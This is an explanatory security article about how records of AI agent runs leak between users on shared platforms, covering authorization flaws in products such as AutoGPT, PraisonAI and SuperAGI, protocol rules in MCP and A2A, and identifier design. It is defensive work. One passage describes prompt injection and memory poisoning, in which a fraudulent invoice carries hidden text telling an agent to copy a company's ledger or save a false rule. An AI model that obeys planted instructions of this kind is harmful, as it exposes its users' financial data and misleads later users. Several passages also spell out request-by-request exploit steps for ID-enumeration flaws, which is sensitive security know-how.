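# Stored agent runs on shared AI platforms: how they leak between users, and how to prevent it

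## What an agent platform keeps from each run, and how it can reach another user

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or code. Many organisations use agents through a shared platform, a service that runs agents for many customers on common infrastructure and keeps a record of what each agent did. People use these records to resume interrupted work, find errors and check what happened. The records also contain much of what the agent read, and sometimes the wrong person can obtain them. Some platforms also give old records to agents working for other people, so one customer's material can appear in another's work even if nobody asked for it.

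A run is one execution of an agent, from a request to the final answer. The model reads the request and proposes a tool call, such as a database query. The platform carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model gives its final answer. The tool results are intermediate outputs, and the user may never see them.

Vendors use different terms for agent runs. Microsoft speaks of runs that belong to a thread, meaning a conversation between a user and an agent, while GitHub calls one execution a session. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 GitHub sessions from public code repositories. A session's log holds the user's prompt, the text of the agent's reasoning, what the agent passed to each tool, what came back, and how many tokens (units of text) each step used. Sessions with a non-empty log averaged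 45.6 tool calls.

### What one run leaves behind

In a smaller case, Ana works in the accounts department of a company called Alder, and Ben works at Birch, which has no dealings with Alder but uses the same agent platform. Ana asks an agent to reconcile last month's supplier invoices with Alder's payments, which takes the agent 12 tool calls. Afterwards, the platform and its own suppliers hold 56 items from the run.

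| Item | Content in Ana's run | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Her instruction to the agent | 1 |
| Tool arguments | Search terms, database queries, account numbers | 12 |
| Tool results | Supplier emails, ledger extracts, bank transactions | 12 |
| Final answer | A summary of matched and unmatched invoices | 1 |
| Trace copies | Duplicates of the 26 records above, in a tracing service | 26 |
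| Files | A spreadsheet of matches, a list of exceptions, a bank statement | 3 |
| Memory entry | "Treat a payment up to 2% below the invoice as settled" | 1 |
| Total | | 56 |

Ana reads the answer and opens the spreadsheet. The other 54 items are out of her sight, though she wrote one of them herself.

The trace copies are easy to overlook. Developers use a tracing service to follow an agent's steps and find faults, and it is a separate system, often run by another company. Alder may be sending data to one without anyone there having chosen to. The software kit for Sentry, one such service, records the inputs and outputs of models and tools by default. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* points out that OpenAI's kit for building agents also has tracing on by default and sends the traces to OpenAI's servers. So even if a platform guards its own database well,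 a full second copy of Ana's run can be stored under someone else's access rules.

The table does not list saved state because the example platform resumes a run from the 26 records. Other designs store state separately. LangGraph, an agent framework from the company LangChain, saves a snapshot of the agent's state, called a checkpoint, at every step. A sequence of two steps leaves four checkpoints: one before the input, one after it and one after each step. Ana's run, which alternated 13 model turns with 12 tool calls, would therefore leave 27 checkpoints in addition to the 56 items. When agents divide a task among themselves, there are more kinds of record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes messages between agents, retrieved documents, memory operations and intermediate claims in its definition of an agent's traces.

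### Why platforms keep it

The most obvious reason to store a run is to be able to continue it later. A run may crash halfway, or pause until a person approves a payment, and that person must be able to see the state of the work first. LangChain lists crash recovery and human approval as uses for checkpoints, along with replaying an earlier run from a chosen point. Microsoft's *Agent runtime components* describes conversations in Foundry, the company's agent platform, as durable objects with unique identifiers. They store tool calls and tool outputs as well as messages, so a user who returns later can continue from the same place.

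Debugging needs the most detail. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, annotated 220 failed runs with the step at which each failure became inevitable, then tested how well automated methods could find that step. One of the better methods found it in about 30% of cases when given the complete trace, including each agent's inputs, and in 17% when given only the agents' outputs. Even with the complete trace, the method missed the step in most cases, which suggests that developers will keep wanting more detail.

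Platforms also keep runs for accountability. A correct answer does not show which evidence supported it or whether each tool call was justified, as Wang and colleagues observe, so an auditor also needs the steps. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists several uses of an audit trail, including investigating break-ins, checking permissions and human approvals, and accounting for resources and cost. Alder's bill depends on the same records as the audit. The paper also warns that the trail may hold sensitive content. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that keeping everything creates a security liability, but that an audit is impossible if everything is deleted.

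Reuse is the newest reason to store runs and the one that matters most for Ben. An agent that has already worked out how to reconcile invoices could do it faster next time if it kept the method. Foundry now offers what Microsoft calls procedural memory, which InfoQ (2026) describes as a way for agents to learn how to carry out work across runs. LangGraph similarly ties checkpoints to one thread and uses a separate store to keep preferences, facts and shared knowledge across threads.

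*GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gathered 4,112,526 run records from 25,014 automated agent workflows on GitHub, covering about 13 months. GitHub deletes such records after 400 days and public logs after at most 90 days, whereas Foundry keeps data until somebody deletes it.

### Why a run record is more sensitive than a chat log

A chat log contains what a person typed and the replies. Ana typed one instruction, but her agent used her permissions to read a mailbox, a ledger and a bank account, and the platform stored what the agent found. The sensitivity of a run record therefore depends much more on what the agent could reach than on how careful the user was about what they typed.

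Stored agent runs can contain many copies of the same credential. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) searched 45 real coding-agent sessions from one developer's workstation for strings that looked like passwords, keys or access tokens. They found them in 1,326 records across 16 sessions. Only 44 of those records were prompts written by the human; 654 were messages from the agent and 628 were arguments to tools. The agents had repeated secrets in their own text and passed them into commands. Pattern matching of this kind overcounts, and a firmer figure is the 208 matches with recognisable token formats, which were copies of five distinct tokens. Data from one developer cannot establish a general rate, but agents can copy secrets in this way whoever the developer is.

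*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes the general form of that mechanism, in which anything that enters the text a model reads may be copied into the conversation, the traces, the messages between agents and the visible output. Secrets often enter by accident. Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent a new ability. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found, because agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints into the model's context. A line that a programmer once printed to a private terminal now becomes a tool result, and the platform stores it. Microsoft's advice that customers keep secrets out of prompts and conversation history is sound, but Ana cannot follow it when the secret arrives in a tool's reply.

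Personal and commercial data spread in the same way. For *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business, each with a set of sensitive fields and a list of the few that the task required. They counted a leak whenever an unnecessary field appeared in the final answer, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs or files. In a sample of 100 tasks per model, the agents sent unnecessary sensitive data to tools in 62% to 86% of cases, and such data appeared in logs even more often. In more than 65% of cases, the data leaked through tool inputs or logs but not the final answer, so checking only the answers would have missed it. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may leak less, so the pattern is more informative than the exact percentages. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish this kind of exposure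 from actual harm, which occurs only if someone without a right to the data obtains it.

### Who has a right to see a run

Two checks control who can read a stored run. Authentication establishes who is asking, usually through a login. Authorization determines whether that person may have what they requested. Ben is a customer with a valid password, so he passes authentication, but he should fail authorization whenever he requests one of Ana's runs.

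Software often checks that a user has logged in but not that the user may see the record requested. In April 2026 a security researcher reported that a free account on Lovable, an AI coding platform, gave access to other users' source code, chat history and database credentials, according to SC Media's *Lovable AI coding platform faces scrutiny over data exposure*. Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach* reports that this took only a few requests to the platform's programming interface. The researcher had logged in properly, but the server lacked an adequate ownership check, which tests at each request whether the caller may see that particular record. Security specialists call this flaw insecure direct object reference (IDOR) or broken object level authorization (BOLA).

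An ownership check can treat either a tenant or a user as the owner. A tenant is a customer, usually an organisation, whose data the platform must keep apart from other customers' data. Alder and Birch are tenants. A user is a person within a tenant. Tenant isolation means that nothing done for one tenant can read or change another's data. It would keep Ana's run from Ben, but not from a colleague in her own organisation. If Ana's next task is to reconcile the payroll, that colleague should not be able to read the result. Memory needs the same distinction. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents with read-only access to a store for the whole organisation, and read and write access to a separate store for each user.

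Some stored runs are public by design. GitHub displays every agent session and its log on public repositories, so Richards and colleagues could collect them without asking the developers. These logs count as a leak only if a developer reasonably thought they were private.

### Three routes from Ana to Ben

Ben may fetch the run himself. Stored runs have identifiers, and a web page that displays a run sends its identifier to the server. If Ben substitutes the identifier of Ana's run and the server doesn't check who owns it, he receives her run. In some systems he would not need the identifier. LangGraph looks up checkpoints by thread identifier, and a call that omits it returns the checkpoints of every thread. LangChain offers this for building administrators' views, but the lookup key doesn't include an owner, so an application that exposes the function to customers has to check ownership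 itself.

The second route requires no request for Ana's data. Suppose the platform lets agents consult a shared memory, a store of past runs or of lessons drawn from them. Ben asks for help with Birch's invoices, and the agent searches the store for similar work and finds Ana's entry about payments up to 2% short. The entry may disclose something about Alder, such as the terms it has agreed with its suppliers. It may also be wrong for Birch, whose suppliers expect payment in full, and then Ben's agent marks unpaid balances as settled. Ben would have trouble noticing either problem, because he sees an answer about his own invoices. An ownership check on the page that displays runs does not help, because the agent reads the entry from the store, not from that page.

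Shared infrastructure can also expose one customer's data to another. The platform may run both customers' agents in the same sandbox, a closed computing environment for code and files, and fail to delete Ana's bank statement before Ben's agent starts. A cache may return Ana's result to Ben's query. Platforms differ in how much they share. GitHub starts each session in a fresh sandbox. Foundry's basic setup keeps customers' data in a storage account that Microsoft manages, where software separates each customer's data from the others', while its standard setup puts the data in the customer's own cloud resources.

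The 56 items may reach Ben by different routes. The memory entry is most likely to reach him through reuse, the three files through a leftover sandbox or a carelessly shared link, and the trace copies through a tracing-service account with wider access than intended.

### Who is behind a leak

An attacker may need only an ordinary account. On a platform with a free tier, anyone can create one in a few minutes, as the researcher did at Lovable, so requiring a login keeps out few determined attackers.

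An outsider with no account can attack through what the agent reads. A fraudulent supplier could email Alder an invoice with small print telling the agent to copy the ledger into a message or save a false rule in memory. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is called memory poisoning when the aim is to plant a record in shared memory that will harm later users. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat such outsiders as the weaker kind of adversary because they control only what the agent observes. The stronger kind has taken over a tool or another component, or is an insider with legitimate credentials.

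Often there is no attacker. Halborn, a blockchain security firm, attributes the Lovable flaw to an accidental regression in how the platform managed permissions, and describes the exposed material more narrowly than the researcher did, as the chat histories of public projects. Someone still had to read them, but no attacker had created the exposure. In the reuse case, even the reader did nothing wrong. Ana's 2% rule was correct for Alder, nobody tricked the agent into saving it, and Ben asked an ordinary question. This kind of harm is called cross-user contamination. *AgentLeak* reports that unnecessary sensitive data appeared in messages between agents in 69.3% of runs with no adversary, compared with 70.6% with the weaker kind of adversary and 66.3% with the stronger. Those runs measured over-sharing within a single task and did not involve a second customer, but they suggest that a platform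 which watches only for attacks will miss much of what spreads the data.

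## Checking who owns a run each time it is fetched

Most of the platforms described below checked something about the caller before returning a stored run, but not whether the caller owned it. They confirmed that the caller had logged in, belonged to some workspace or could use a certain agent, none of which gave the caller a right to the record.

### A check on the agent but not on the run

AutoGPT is a platform on which people build and run agents. Its external API, which lets outside programs use the platform, returned the results of a stored run when a request named both an agent and a run. NVD's *CVE-2025-53944 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, says that the server checked whether the caller had access to the agent but not whether the caller owned the run. Suppose that Alder and Birch both used AutoGPT and that Ben had come across the identifier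 of Ana's run. The request would have gone as follows.

1. Ben's program sends his own API key, the identifier of an agent he may use, and the identifier of Ana's run.
2. The server recognises Ben from the key and looks up the agent. Ben may use that agent, so the check passes.
3. The server looks up the run's steps by the run identifier alone and finds Ana's.
4. It returns the inputs and outputs of those steps to Ben.

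The two identifiers did not even have to match, because the server never tested whether the run had come from the agent named beside it. In simplified form, the faulty and the corrected versions look like this:

```
# Faulty
agent = find_agent(id = agent_id, usable_by = caller)
if agent is none: return NOT_FOUND
return find_steps(run = run_id)

# Corrected
agent = find_agent(id = agent_id, usable_by = caller)
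if agent is none: return NOT_FOUND
run = find_run(id = run_id, agent = agent_id, owner = caller)
if run is none: return NOT_FOUND
return find_steps(run = run.id)
```

The corrected query adds two conditions, that the run belongs to the named agent and that it belongs to the user requesting it. The second matters more because AutoGPT has public agents that anyone may use. If the server checked only the agent, every user of a public agent could still read every other user's runs of it.

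Ben would have needed a valid key with permission to read agents, access to any one agent, and the identifier of Ana's run. The identifier was a long random string, so he would have had to find it somewhere, such as in a log or an error message. With all three, he could not have changed anything, but he could have read whatever Ana had typed into the agent's input fields, which on such platforms can include passwords and keys for other services.

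AutoGPT's internal interface already checked both identifiers properly, but a second route to the same records lacked this check. Every version up to 0.6.15 had the flaw, and version 0.6.16 fixed it in July 2025.

### The same results through a live stream

AutoGPT had fixed a related flaw three months earlier. While a run is in progress, the platform sends the result of each step to the user's screen over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so the server can send data without waiting for a request. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-31494 Detail*, the server sent these updates to everyone subscribed to a given agent and version, and it let users subscribe to other people's agents.

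The first fault can leak data between two people who are both using the product as intended, whereas the second requires a user to go looking for other people's agents. AutoGPT's *Cross-user sharing of node execution results through WebSockets API* (2025) gives the platform's marketplace as an example, since many users there have access to the same agent. If Ana and Ben had both picked the same invoice agent there and had it open at the same time, Ben could have received extracts from Alder's ledger while waiting for his own results. A stricter check on who may subscribe to the agent would not have prevented this, because both were entitled to use it. The server has to send each update only to the owner of the run.

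Updates did not leak between separate installations of AutoGPT, so installations with a single user were unaffected. On a private installation with a list of approved users, only people the administrator had approved could receive the updates. This would keep outsiders from seeing Alder's runs, but if Ana ran the payroll, other approved users could still receive updates from her run. Version 0.6.1 fixed the stream in April 2025, but the external API kept leaking stored results until July.

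A live connection may also accept input. Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Hijacking of Unauthenticated Chat Execution* describes a flaw in n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. n8n's hosted chat feature did not check whether a new connection was allowed to join a run. A stranger without an account who knew the identifier of a waiting run could receive the question meant for the real user and answer it, for example by approving a payment. The attack worked only on installations with a public hosted chat, and the flaw scored 5.4 out of 10 for severity.

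A builder should begin by listing every way a stored run can leave the platform. These include the page that displays the run, the API, the live stream, exports, and tools that grade or summarise past runs. Exports are easy to get wrong because a background job often runs them. Ben's browser sends a list of runs to export, and minutes later a program with access to the whole database collects them. If the server checked only that Ben may use the export button, the export will include any run he listed, even another user's.

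### Twenty, PraisonAI and SuperAGI

One of the faulty routes in Twenty, an open-source customer relationship manager with AI agents, was its agent monitor, an evaluation tool that shows what an agent did in each turn of a conversation. NVD's *CVE-2026-55583 Detail* explains that the database table of turns had a column for the workspace, Twenty's name for a tenant's area, but the query did not use it. The server checked only that the caller was logged in to some workspace. Anyone with access to the AI settings, which workspace owners have by default, could read another workspace's chat text, tool calls and tool outputs if they knew the agent's identifier.

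The function for grading a turn had the same gap. A caller could make it send another customer's turn to the installation's default language model and save the evaluation in that customer's workspace. The identifiers were too long to guess, but they appeared in the web address of the settings page, so a screenshot or pasted link could reveal them. Version 2.9.0 fixed both functions in 2026.

PraisonAI Platform, which manages teams of agents, used web addresses that contained a workspace identifier and an object identifier. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-47399* (2026), the server checked that the caller was a member of the workspace in the address, then fetched the object by its identifier without checking that it belonged to that workspace. Ben could enter his own workspace's identifier with the identifier of one of Alder's objects, and then read, change or delete that object. The affected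 objects included agents, projects, issues and comments. These are not run logs, but an agent's configuration and the comments on a project may contain much of the same material.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-47419* (2026) traces the fault in the agent pages to a database query that selected an agent by its identifier without checking the workspace. As with AutoGPT, the same program contained a correct example, in this case the code for managing members, which looked up records by both workspace and user.

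GCVE's *CVE-2026-47407* (2026) describes two defaults that made the problem worse. Anyone could register an account without confirming an email address, and any ordinary workspace member could promote themselves to owner. Version 0.1.4 fixed both defaults and the lookups.

SuperAGI, another open-source agent platform, checked less than the others. *SuperAGI up to c3c1982 Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key (CWE-639)* (Eric-z, 2026) reported that the functions for reading and updating a run checked only that the caller was logged in. A logged-in user could therefore read the configuration and history of another organisation's run, stop it, or restart it at that organisation's expense. Commands that act on a run need ownership checks as much as requests to read it do.

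GCVE's *CVE-2026-6612* (2026) lists every SuperAGI release from 0.0.1 to 0.0.14 as affected and names no fixed version. The vendor did not reply to the report. Anyone who runs SuperAGI for more than one organisation should assume the ownership check is missing and add it.

| Flaw | What another user could reach | Severity score | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT live updates (CVE-2025-31494) | Results of each step during a run | 3.5 | 0.6.1 |
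| AutoGPT external API (CVE-2025-53944) | Inputs and results of stored runs | 7.7 | 0.6.16 |
| Twenty agent monitor (CVE-2026-55583) | Chat text, tool calls and tool outputs | 7.6 | 2.9.0 |
| PraisonAI workspace objects (CVE-2026-47399) | Agents, projects, issues and comments | 8.8 | 0.1.4 |
| PraisonAI agents (CVE-2026-47419) | Agents and their settings | 8.3 | 0.1.4 |
| PraisonAI objects and roles (CVE-2026-47407) | Workspace objects and control of the workspace | 9.4 (CVSS 4.0) | 0.1.4 |
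| SuperAGI runs (CVE-2026-6612) | Run configuration, history and status | 6.3 | None listed |

### What the severity scores measure

The scores in the table use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), except where marked, and run from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much confidential data the flaw exposes, and a formula turns the answers into a score.

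Both AutoGPT flaws delivered the results of other people's runs, but their severity scores differ because the assessors answered three questions differently. OSV's *CVE-2025-31494* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives the live stream flaw a score of 3.5 (low), while OSV's *CVE-2025-53944* (2025) gives the external API flaw 7.7 (high). For the live stream, the assessors judged that the attack depended on some action by a user, that its effects stayed within one component, and that the loss of confidentiality was low. If they had rated the loss of confidentiality as high and changed nothing else, the formula would have given 5.7.

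One argument for the lower rating was that the stream exposed only runs in progress. But someone rating AutoGPT as a product cannot know what a particular customer's agents read, so an installation that summarises public news gets the same score as one that handles bank statements. CVSS has an optional field for how much confidentiality matters to the organisation concerned, but only the operator of an installation can fill it in. The published record of PraisonAI's most severe flaw therefore leaves it undefined.

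Scores for the same flaw can also differ. GCVE lists the SuperAGI flaw at 6.3 under version 3.1 of the scoring system and 5.3 under version 4.0. *CVE-2026-6612* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also lists 6.3 under version 3.1 but 2.1 under version 4.0. The assessor of the SuperAGI flaw rated the loss of confidentiality as low, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52081* (2026) lists it as high for the Twenty flaw, even though both flaws exposed another customer's run history. An operator deciding how quickly to install a fix would do better to consider what the agents can read and how many customers share the installation.

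These records contain no reports of attacks on real customers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency noted a "proof of concept" for the SuperAGI flaw and for two of the PraisonAI ones, meaning that somebody had demonstrated the attack. In September 2026, a statistical forecast in GCVE's entry for CVE-2026-47399 put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 0.5%. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who exploits a missing ownership check logs in normally and sends a well-formed request. The theft looks like ordinary use unless the platform's logs record both who owned each run and who read it.

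### When the platform is itself a customer

A platform often stores part of a run with another company. For example, it may have a model provider store each response, which the platform then fetches when the user returns. The provider separates the platform's data from that of its other customers, but it doesn't separate the data of two users of the platform, Ana and Ben, because both of their requests arrive with the platform's API key.

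OpenAI's Responses API returns a stored response when a request carries the developer's key and the response's identifier. If Ben's browser sends the identifier of Ana's response and the platform forwards it with the developer's key, the API returns Ana's response, because it belongs to the developer's account. LangGraph doesn't include an owner in the key it uses to look up checkpoints. With either product, the application developer has to check that a run belongs to the user requesting it.

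Platforms usually fix this by keeping their own table of owners. When the provider creates a response, the platform saves its identifier along with the tenant and the user who asked for it. When someone later requests that response, the platform checks the table before using its key to fetch it. The platform must also check ownership before letting a user continue an old conversation. If Ben could continue Ana's conversation, the model would receive her earlier messages as context, and he could learn what they said by asking for a summary.

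### What the protocols require

The gap between two layers also appears when agents pass work to outside services. Much of this traffic uses two open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects them to other agents. In both, a "task" is a long job whose result the caller collects later by identifier, so the question of who owns a stored run also applies to a stored task.

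A2A has the clearer rule. AGNTCY, a project that develops identity tools for agents, describes it in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). Version 1.0 of the protocol requires a server to check authorization on every operation, including fetching a task, cancelling it and subscribing to its updates. The server must do this before it runs any query that could reveal whether the task exists, and it may list only the tasks the caller is allowed to see.

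A2A lets each server decide where to draw the boundaries between callers. A server that treats all of Alder as a single caller complies, even though it lets Ana's colleagues read the payroll. If a platform uses the same credentials for all its customers when it calls another platform's agent, the second platform cannot tell Alder from Birch. AGNTCY has outlined a credential that would name the person, the chain of agents acting for that person and the task, but its identity service does not issue one yet. For now, the calling platform has to record which customer each outside task belongs to.

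MCP's ownership rule became weaker in 2026. Under the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a server that received the caller's authorization context (the identity and permissions behind the request) had to tie each task to it and reject attempts by anyone else to read or cancel the task. The release of 28 July 2026 moved tasks into a separate extension, and the security section of the Model Context Protocol extension contains neither rule. It requires identifiers that outsiders cannot guess and states that a server may treat possession of the identifier as permission. It also states that callers can no longer list tasks, and it calls for the usual care with requests for user input.

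The proposal behind the extension, *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), contained the missing rule that servers must check authentication and authorization on each request about a task. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by the AI security company Mindgard, compared the two texts and found that the published section reproduces three of the proposal's four security points word for word and omits this one. The rule was already missing from the first version of the extension's text. The project's list of tests does mention it, with a note that no test can observe it from the messages alone. Mindgard thinks somebody lost the sentence by accident while combining documents. That seems likely, since the list has a similar note about the requirement for unguessable identifiers, which was still published.

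MCP arguably still forbids the leak. Its core specification tells servers to make sure that "no data is returned to unauthorized parties", which on a plain reading covers returning Ana's task to Ben. Mindgard reads the sentence more narrowly because it appears in a passage about whether an access token was issued for the right server. This dispute matters less than what developers do in practice, because they can follow all six steps of MCP's guide for server authors without writing an ownership check.

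Subscriptions raise the same problem as AutoGPT's live stream. Under the extension, a client can ask for notifications about particular tasks, and each notification contains everything a direct request would return, including the final result. The server replies with a list of the tasks it has agreed to report on. It could leave out tasks that belong to someone else at this point, but the extension contains no instruction to do so.

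The change was made partly because permission models differ from server to server and some servers cannot identify their callers at all, as Chang and McCaffrey point out. For example, a tool that runs on one person's laptop may have no login. MCP also removed sessions, which could have tied a task to the connection that created it. The Agentic AI Foundation gives this removal as a reason why listing tasks had become a problem. The older rules made an exception for servers without authorization, which had to use unguessable identifiers and were advised to document the limitation and not to offer lists. A shared platform with customer accounts can always identify its callers, so this exception does not apply to it.

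Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026) reports that the company told the vendor about the omission on 30 July 2026 and published its findings on 20 August. Even if the missing sentence is restored, a buyer cannot treat MCP conformance as evidence that a server checks ownership, because the project's own tests do not cover that check.

### How to write the check

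The safest lookup uses the identifier and the owner in the same query:

```
find_run(run_id, caller):
    select the run where
        id = run_id
        and tenant = caller.tenant
        and (user = caller.user or shared_with includes caller.user)
```

The tenant condition keeps Ben out, and the last line keeps out Ana's colleagues unless she has shared the run with them. The caller's values must come from the login the server has verified. PraisonAI's server took the workspace from the web address, confirmed that the caller belonged to it, and then left the workspace out of the query that fetched the record.

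All code that fetches a run should call this one function, including background jobs and evaluation tools. A background job therefore needs to carry the identity of the person who requested it, so that the function can apply the same conditions when the job runs. Support staff sometimes have a good reason to read runs across customers, and they can use a separate function that has its own permission and log and that ordinary pages cannot call. The database can also enforce the tenant condition, in case someone writes a query without it.

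A new route should refuse everyone until a developer specifies who may use it. PraisonAI's check for workspace membership accepted any member unless the developer required a higher role, and nobody had required one on the routes that change roles or delete a workspace. If the default had been "owner", the same oversight would have locked out some legitimate administrators, who would have complained, whereas people don't complain about having too much access.

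When the run belongs to someone else, the server should reply "not found", exactly as it would for an identifier that does not exist. A reply of "forbidden" confirms that the run exists, so an attacker who tries many identifiers can learn which ones are worth pursuing by other means. A2A defines a single error for both a task that does not exist and one that the caller cannot access. MCP has an error for a nonexistent task but none for a task that belongs to someone else, and Mindgard advises servers to return the same error for both.

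The combined query makes this easy because it finds no row in either case, so the program has only one reply to give. A program that loads the run and then compares the owner can be just as strict, but the developer must keep the wording, status code and response time the same in both cases. The drawback is that Ana will also see "not found" if she opens her own run while logged in to the wrong account. The server can record the true reason in an internal log for the support team. A limit on failed lookups is also useful, since someone working through a list of identifiers will produce many failures.

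Permissions can change after a check has passed. If Alder closes Ana's account while her run is still sending updates, the open connection will keep delivering them unless the server checks her access again or closes the stream. Stored tasks have the same weakness when they outlast the credential that created them. Mindgard recommends that a task not outlast that credential, and that the operator decide in advance what happens to unfinished work when someone revokes the credential.

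## Choosing run identifiers, share links and file addresses

Most of the flaws above required an attacker to know the identifier of someone else's record. Long random identifiers prevent guessing, but they don't replace an ownership check, because an attacker can often find an identifier that somebody has already copied, logged or posted.

### How long guessing takes

Many databases number their records in order. SuperAGI numbers its runs this way, and the attack that Eric-z reported began by fetching run 1. If a platform has stored a million runs this way and does not check that the requester owns them, an attacker can read them all by requesting each number in turn. At 10 requests a second, this takes about 28 hours.

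The usual alternative is a universally unique identifier (UUID), a 128-bit value that any program can create without a central register. Version 4 uses six bits to mark the format and fills the other 122 at random, which allows 2¹²², or about 5.3 × 10³⁶, different values. If a platform has stored a billion runs, one value in 5.3 × 10²⁷ belongs to a stored run. An attacker making a million guesses a second should then take about 5.3 × 10²¹ seconds, or 1.7 × 10¹⁴ years, to find the first one.

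A version 7 UUID begins with its creation time in milliseconds and has 74 bits left for random data. Databases handle these identifiers faster because new records sit next to each other in the index. RFC Editor's *RFC 9562*, the internet standard that defines UUIDs, reports a speedup of tenfold or more in some cases. An attacker can skip times when the platform was not running, which leaves far fewer values to try, but still too many for guessing to work.

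| Identifier | Requests needed | At 10 a second | At 1 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, a million runs | 10⁶ to read every run | 28 hours | 1 second |
| UUID version 7, a billion runs created over one year | 6 × 10²³ for the first hit | 2 × 10¹⁵ years | 2 × 10¹⁰ years |
| UUID version 4, a billion runs | 5 × 10²⁷ for the first hit | 2 × 10¹⁹ years | 2 × 10¹⁴ years |

The last two rows assume the random bits are unpredictable, which depends on the software that generates them. dotat.at's *Cracking Phobos UUID* describes an attack on version 4 UUIDs from the standard library of the programming language D. After collecting 156 UUIDs, an attacker could find the next one in at most 8,192 requests, which takes less than 14 minutes at 10 requests a second. On an agent platform, anyone with an account could collect 156 identifiers by starting 156 runs. The UUID standard recommends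 a cryptographically secure generator, whose future output nobody can work out from its past output.

Version 7 identifiers can be easier to guess when they are created in the same millisecond. To keep them in order, a program may treat the random part as a counter and increase it for each new identifier. The standard allows increments of 1 but advises against them where identifiers must be hard to guess. With increments of 1, if Ana and Ben start runs in the same millisecond, Ben may be able to find Ana's identifier by adding 1 to his own or subtracting 1.

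### The McHire case

On McHire, a hiring platform used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees, applicants talk to a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found a login link for Paradox staff and got in with "123456" as both username and password. According to their account on ian.sh, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, this made them administrators of a test restaurant. They applied for a job there, opened the application from the restaurant's side and saw that the browser requested it by an ID number, about 64,185,742.

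When they lowered the number, the server returned another applicant's details. The exposed data included names, email addresses, phone numbers, the shifts people could work, and a token for logging in as the applicant and reading the original chat.

The researchers wrote that the flaw exposed more than 64 million applicants, and SecurityWeek repeated the number in its headline, *McDonald's Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications*. The figure matches the identifier the researchers saw, and they did not download the records to count them. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) describes the records as chat interactions, not job applications, and reports that most contained no personal information about a candidate. If so, the number of people affected was probably well below 64 million. The company also reports that the researchers retrieved seven records, five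 of which contained personal details, but seven is too few to test its claim about the rest.

Reading all 64 million records would have taken 74 days at 10 requests a second, or about a week at 100. Paradox found no sign that anyone else had used the test account, which had been idle since 2019. It admitted that its penetration tests (simulated attacks by hired specialists) had missed the flaw. Random identifiers would have stopped the researchers from finding other applicants by trying consecutive numbers, but the server would still have returned any record whose identifier they obtained in another way.

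### How identifiers escape

Ana's run identifier is part of the address of the run's page, so her browser history stores it and a screenshot of the whole window shows it. If the run fails, the error message may include the identifier, and she may paste that message into a support request. The platform also writes the identifier to logs and copies it to the tracing service. Alder may also have set up a webhook, an automatic message from one system to another, that posts a link in a staff chat channel whenever a run finishes. These are all normal uses of an identifier, which exists so that people and programs can refer to the run.

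Run identifiers can also leak through agents, which send much of what they read to a model provider. In a test between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties later opened addresses and used credentials from these prompts. Dragos also found evidence that some providers had been compromised and that some companies reselling access to models had read customers' prompts without permission. An address containing a run identifier could reach outsiders in the same way, however many random bits the identifier had.

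A leaked run identifier is hard to replace. A user can change a leaked password without affecting anything else, but changing a run's identifier would break every reference to it in logs, files, bills and other database tables. The platform would also have to learn of the leak first. An ownership check makes replacement unnecessary, because a stranger who has the identifier still receives "not found".

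The UUID standard tells developers not to assume that UUIDs are hard to guess, and it forbids their use as security capabilities, which it defines as "identifiers whose mere possession grants access". Under a common reading of the Model Context Protocol's tasks extension, a server may treat possession of a task identifier as permission. A server that did so with UUIDs could comply with the extension but break the UUID standard. The RFC Editor's text recommends version 4 over the other versions for any security use.

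Random identifiers are still worth having as a second barrier. When AutoGPT left out its ownership check, an attacker still had to find each run's identifier. Random identifiers also reveal less than sequential numbers or version 7 identifiers. If numbers are sequential, a customer who starts one run on Monday and another on Friday can subtract the first number from the second to learn how many runs the platform started in between. Anyone who sees a version 7 identifier can read when the run was created. A platform that wants the speed of version 7 can use it inside the database and put a separate random value in web addresses.

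### Share links

Sometimes a link has to grant access by itself. Suppose Ana wants to show the reconciliation to Alder's outside auditor, who has no account on the platform. She presses "share" and sends the auditor a link, and the server shows the page to anyone who opens that link.

The link should contain a new random token that serves no other purpose, so Ana can cancel it without affecting the run. To follow the UUID standard, the token should not be a UUID. A string of 256 random bits from a cryptographically secure generator is a good choice. The platform then stores what the token allows:

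```
share:
    token       = 256 random bits
    content     = final answer and list of exceptions, copied on 3 June
    created_by  = Ana
    audience    = anyone with the link
    expires     = 17 June
    revoked     = no
```

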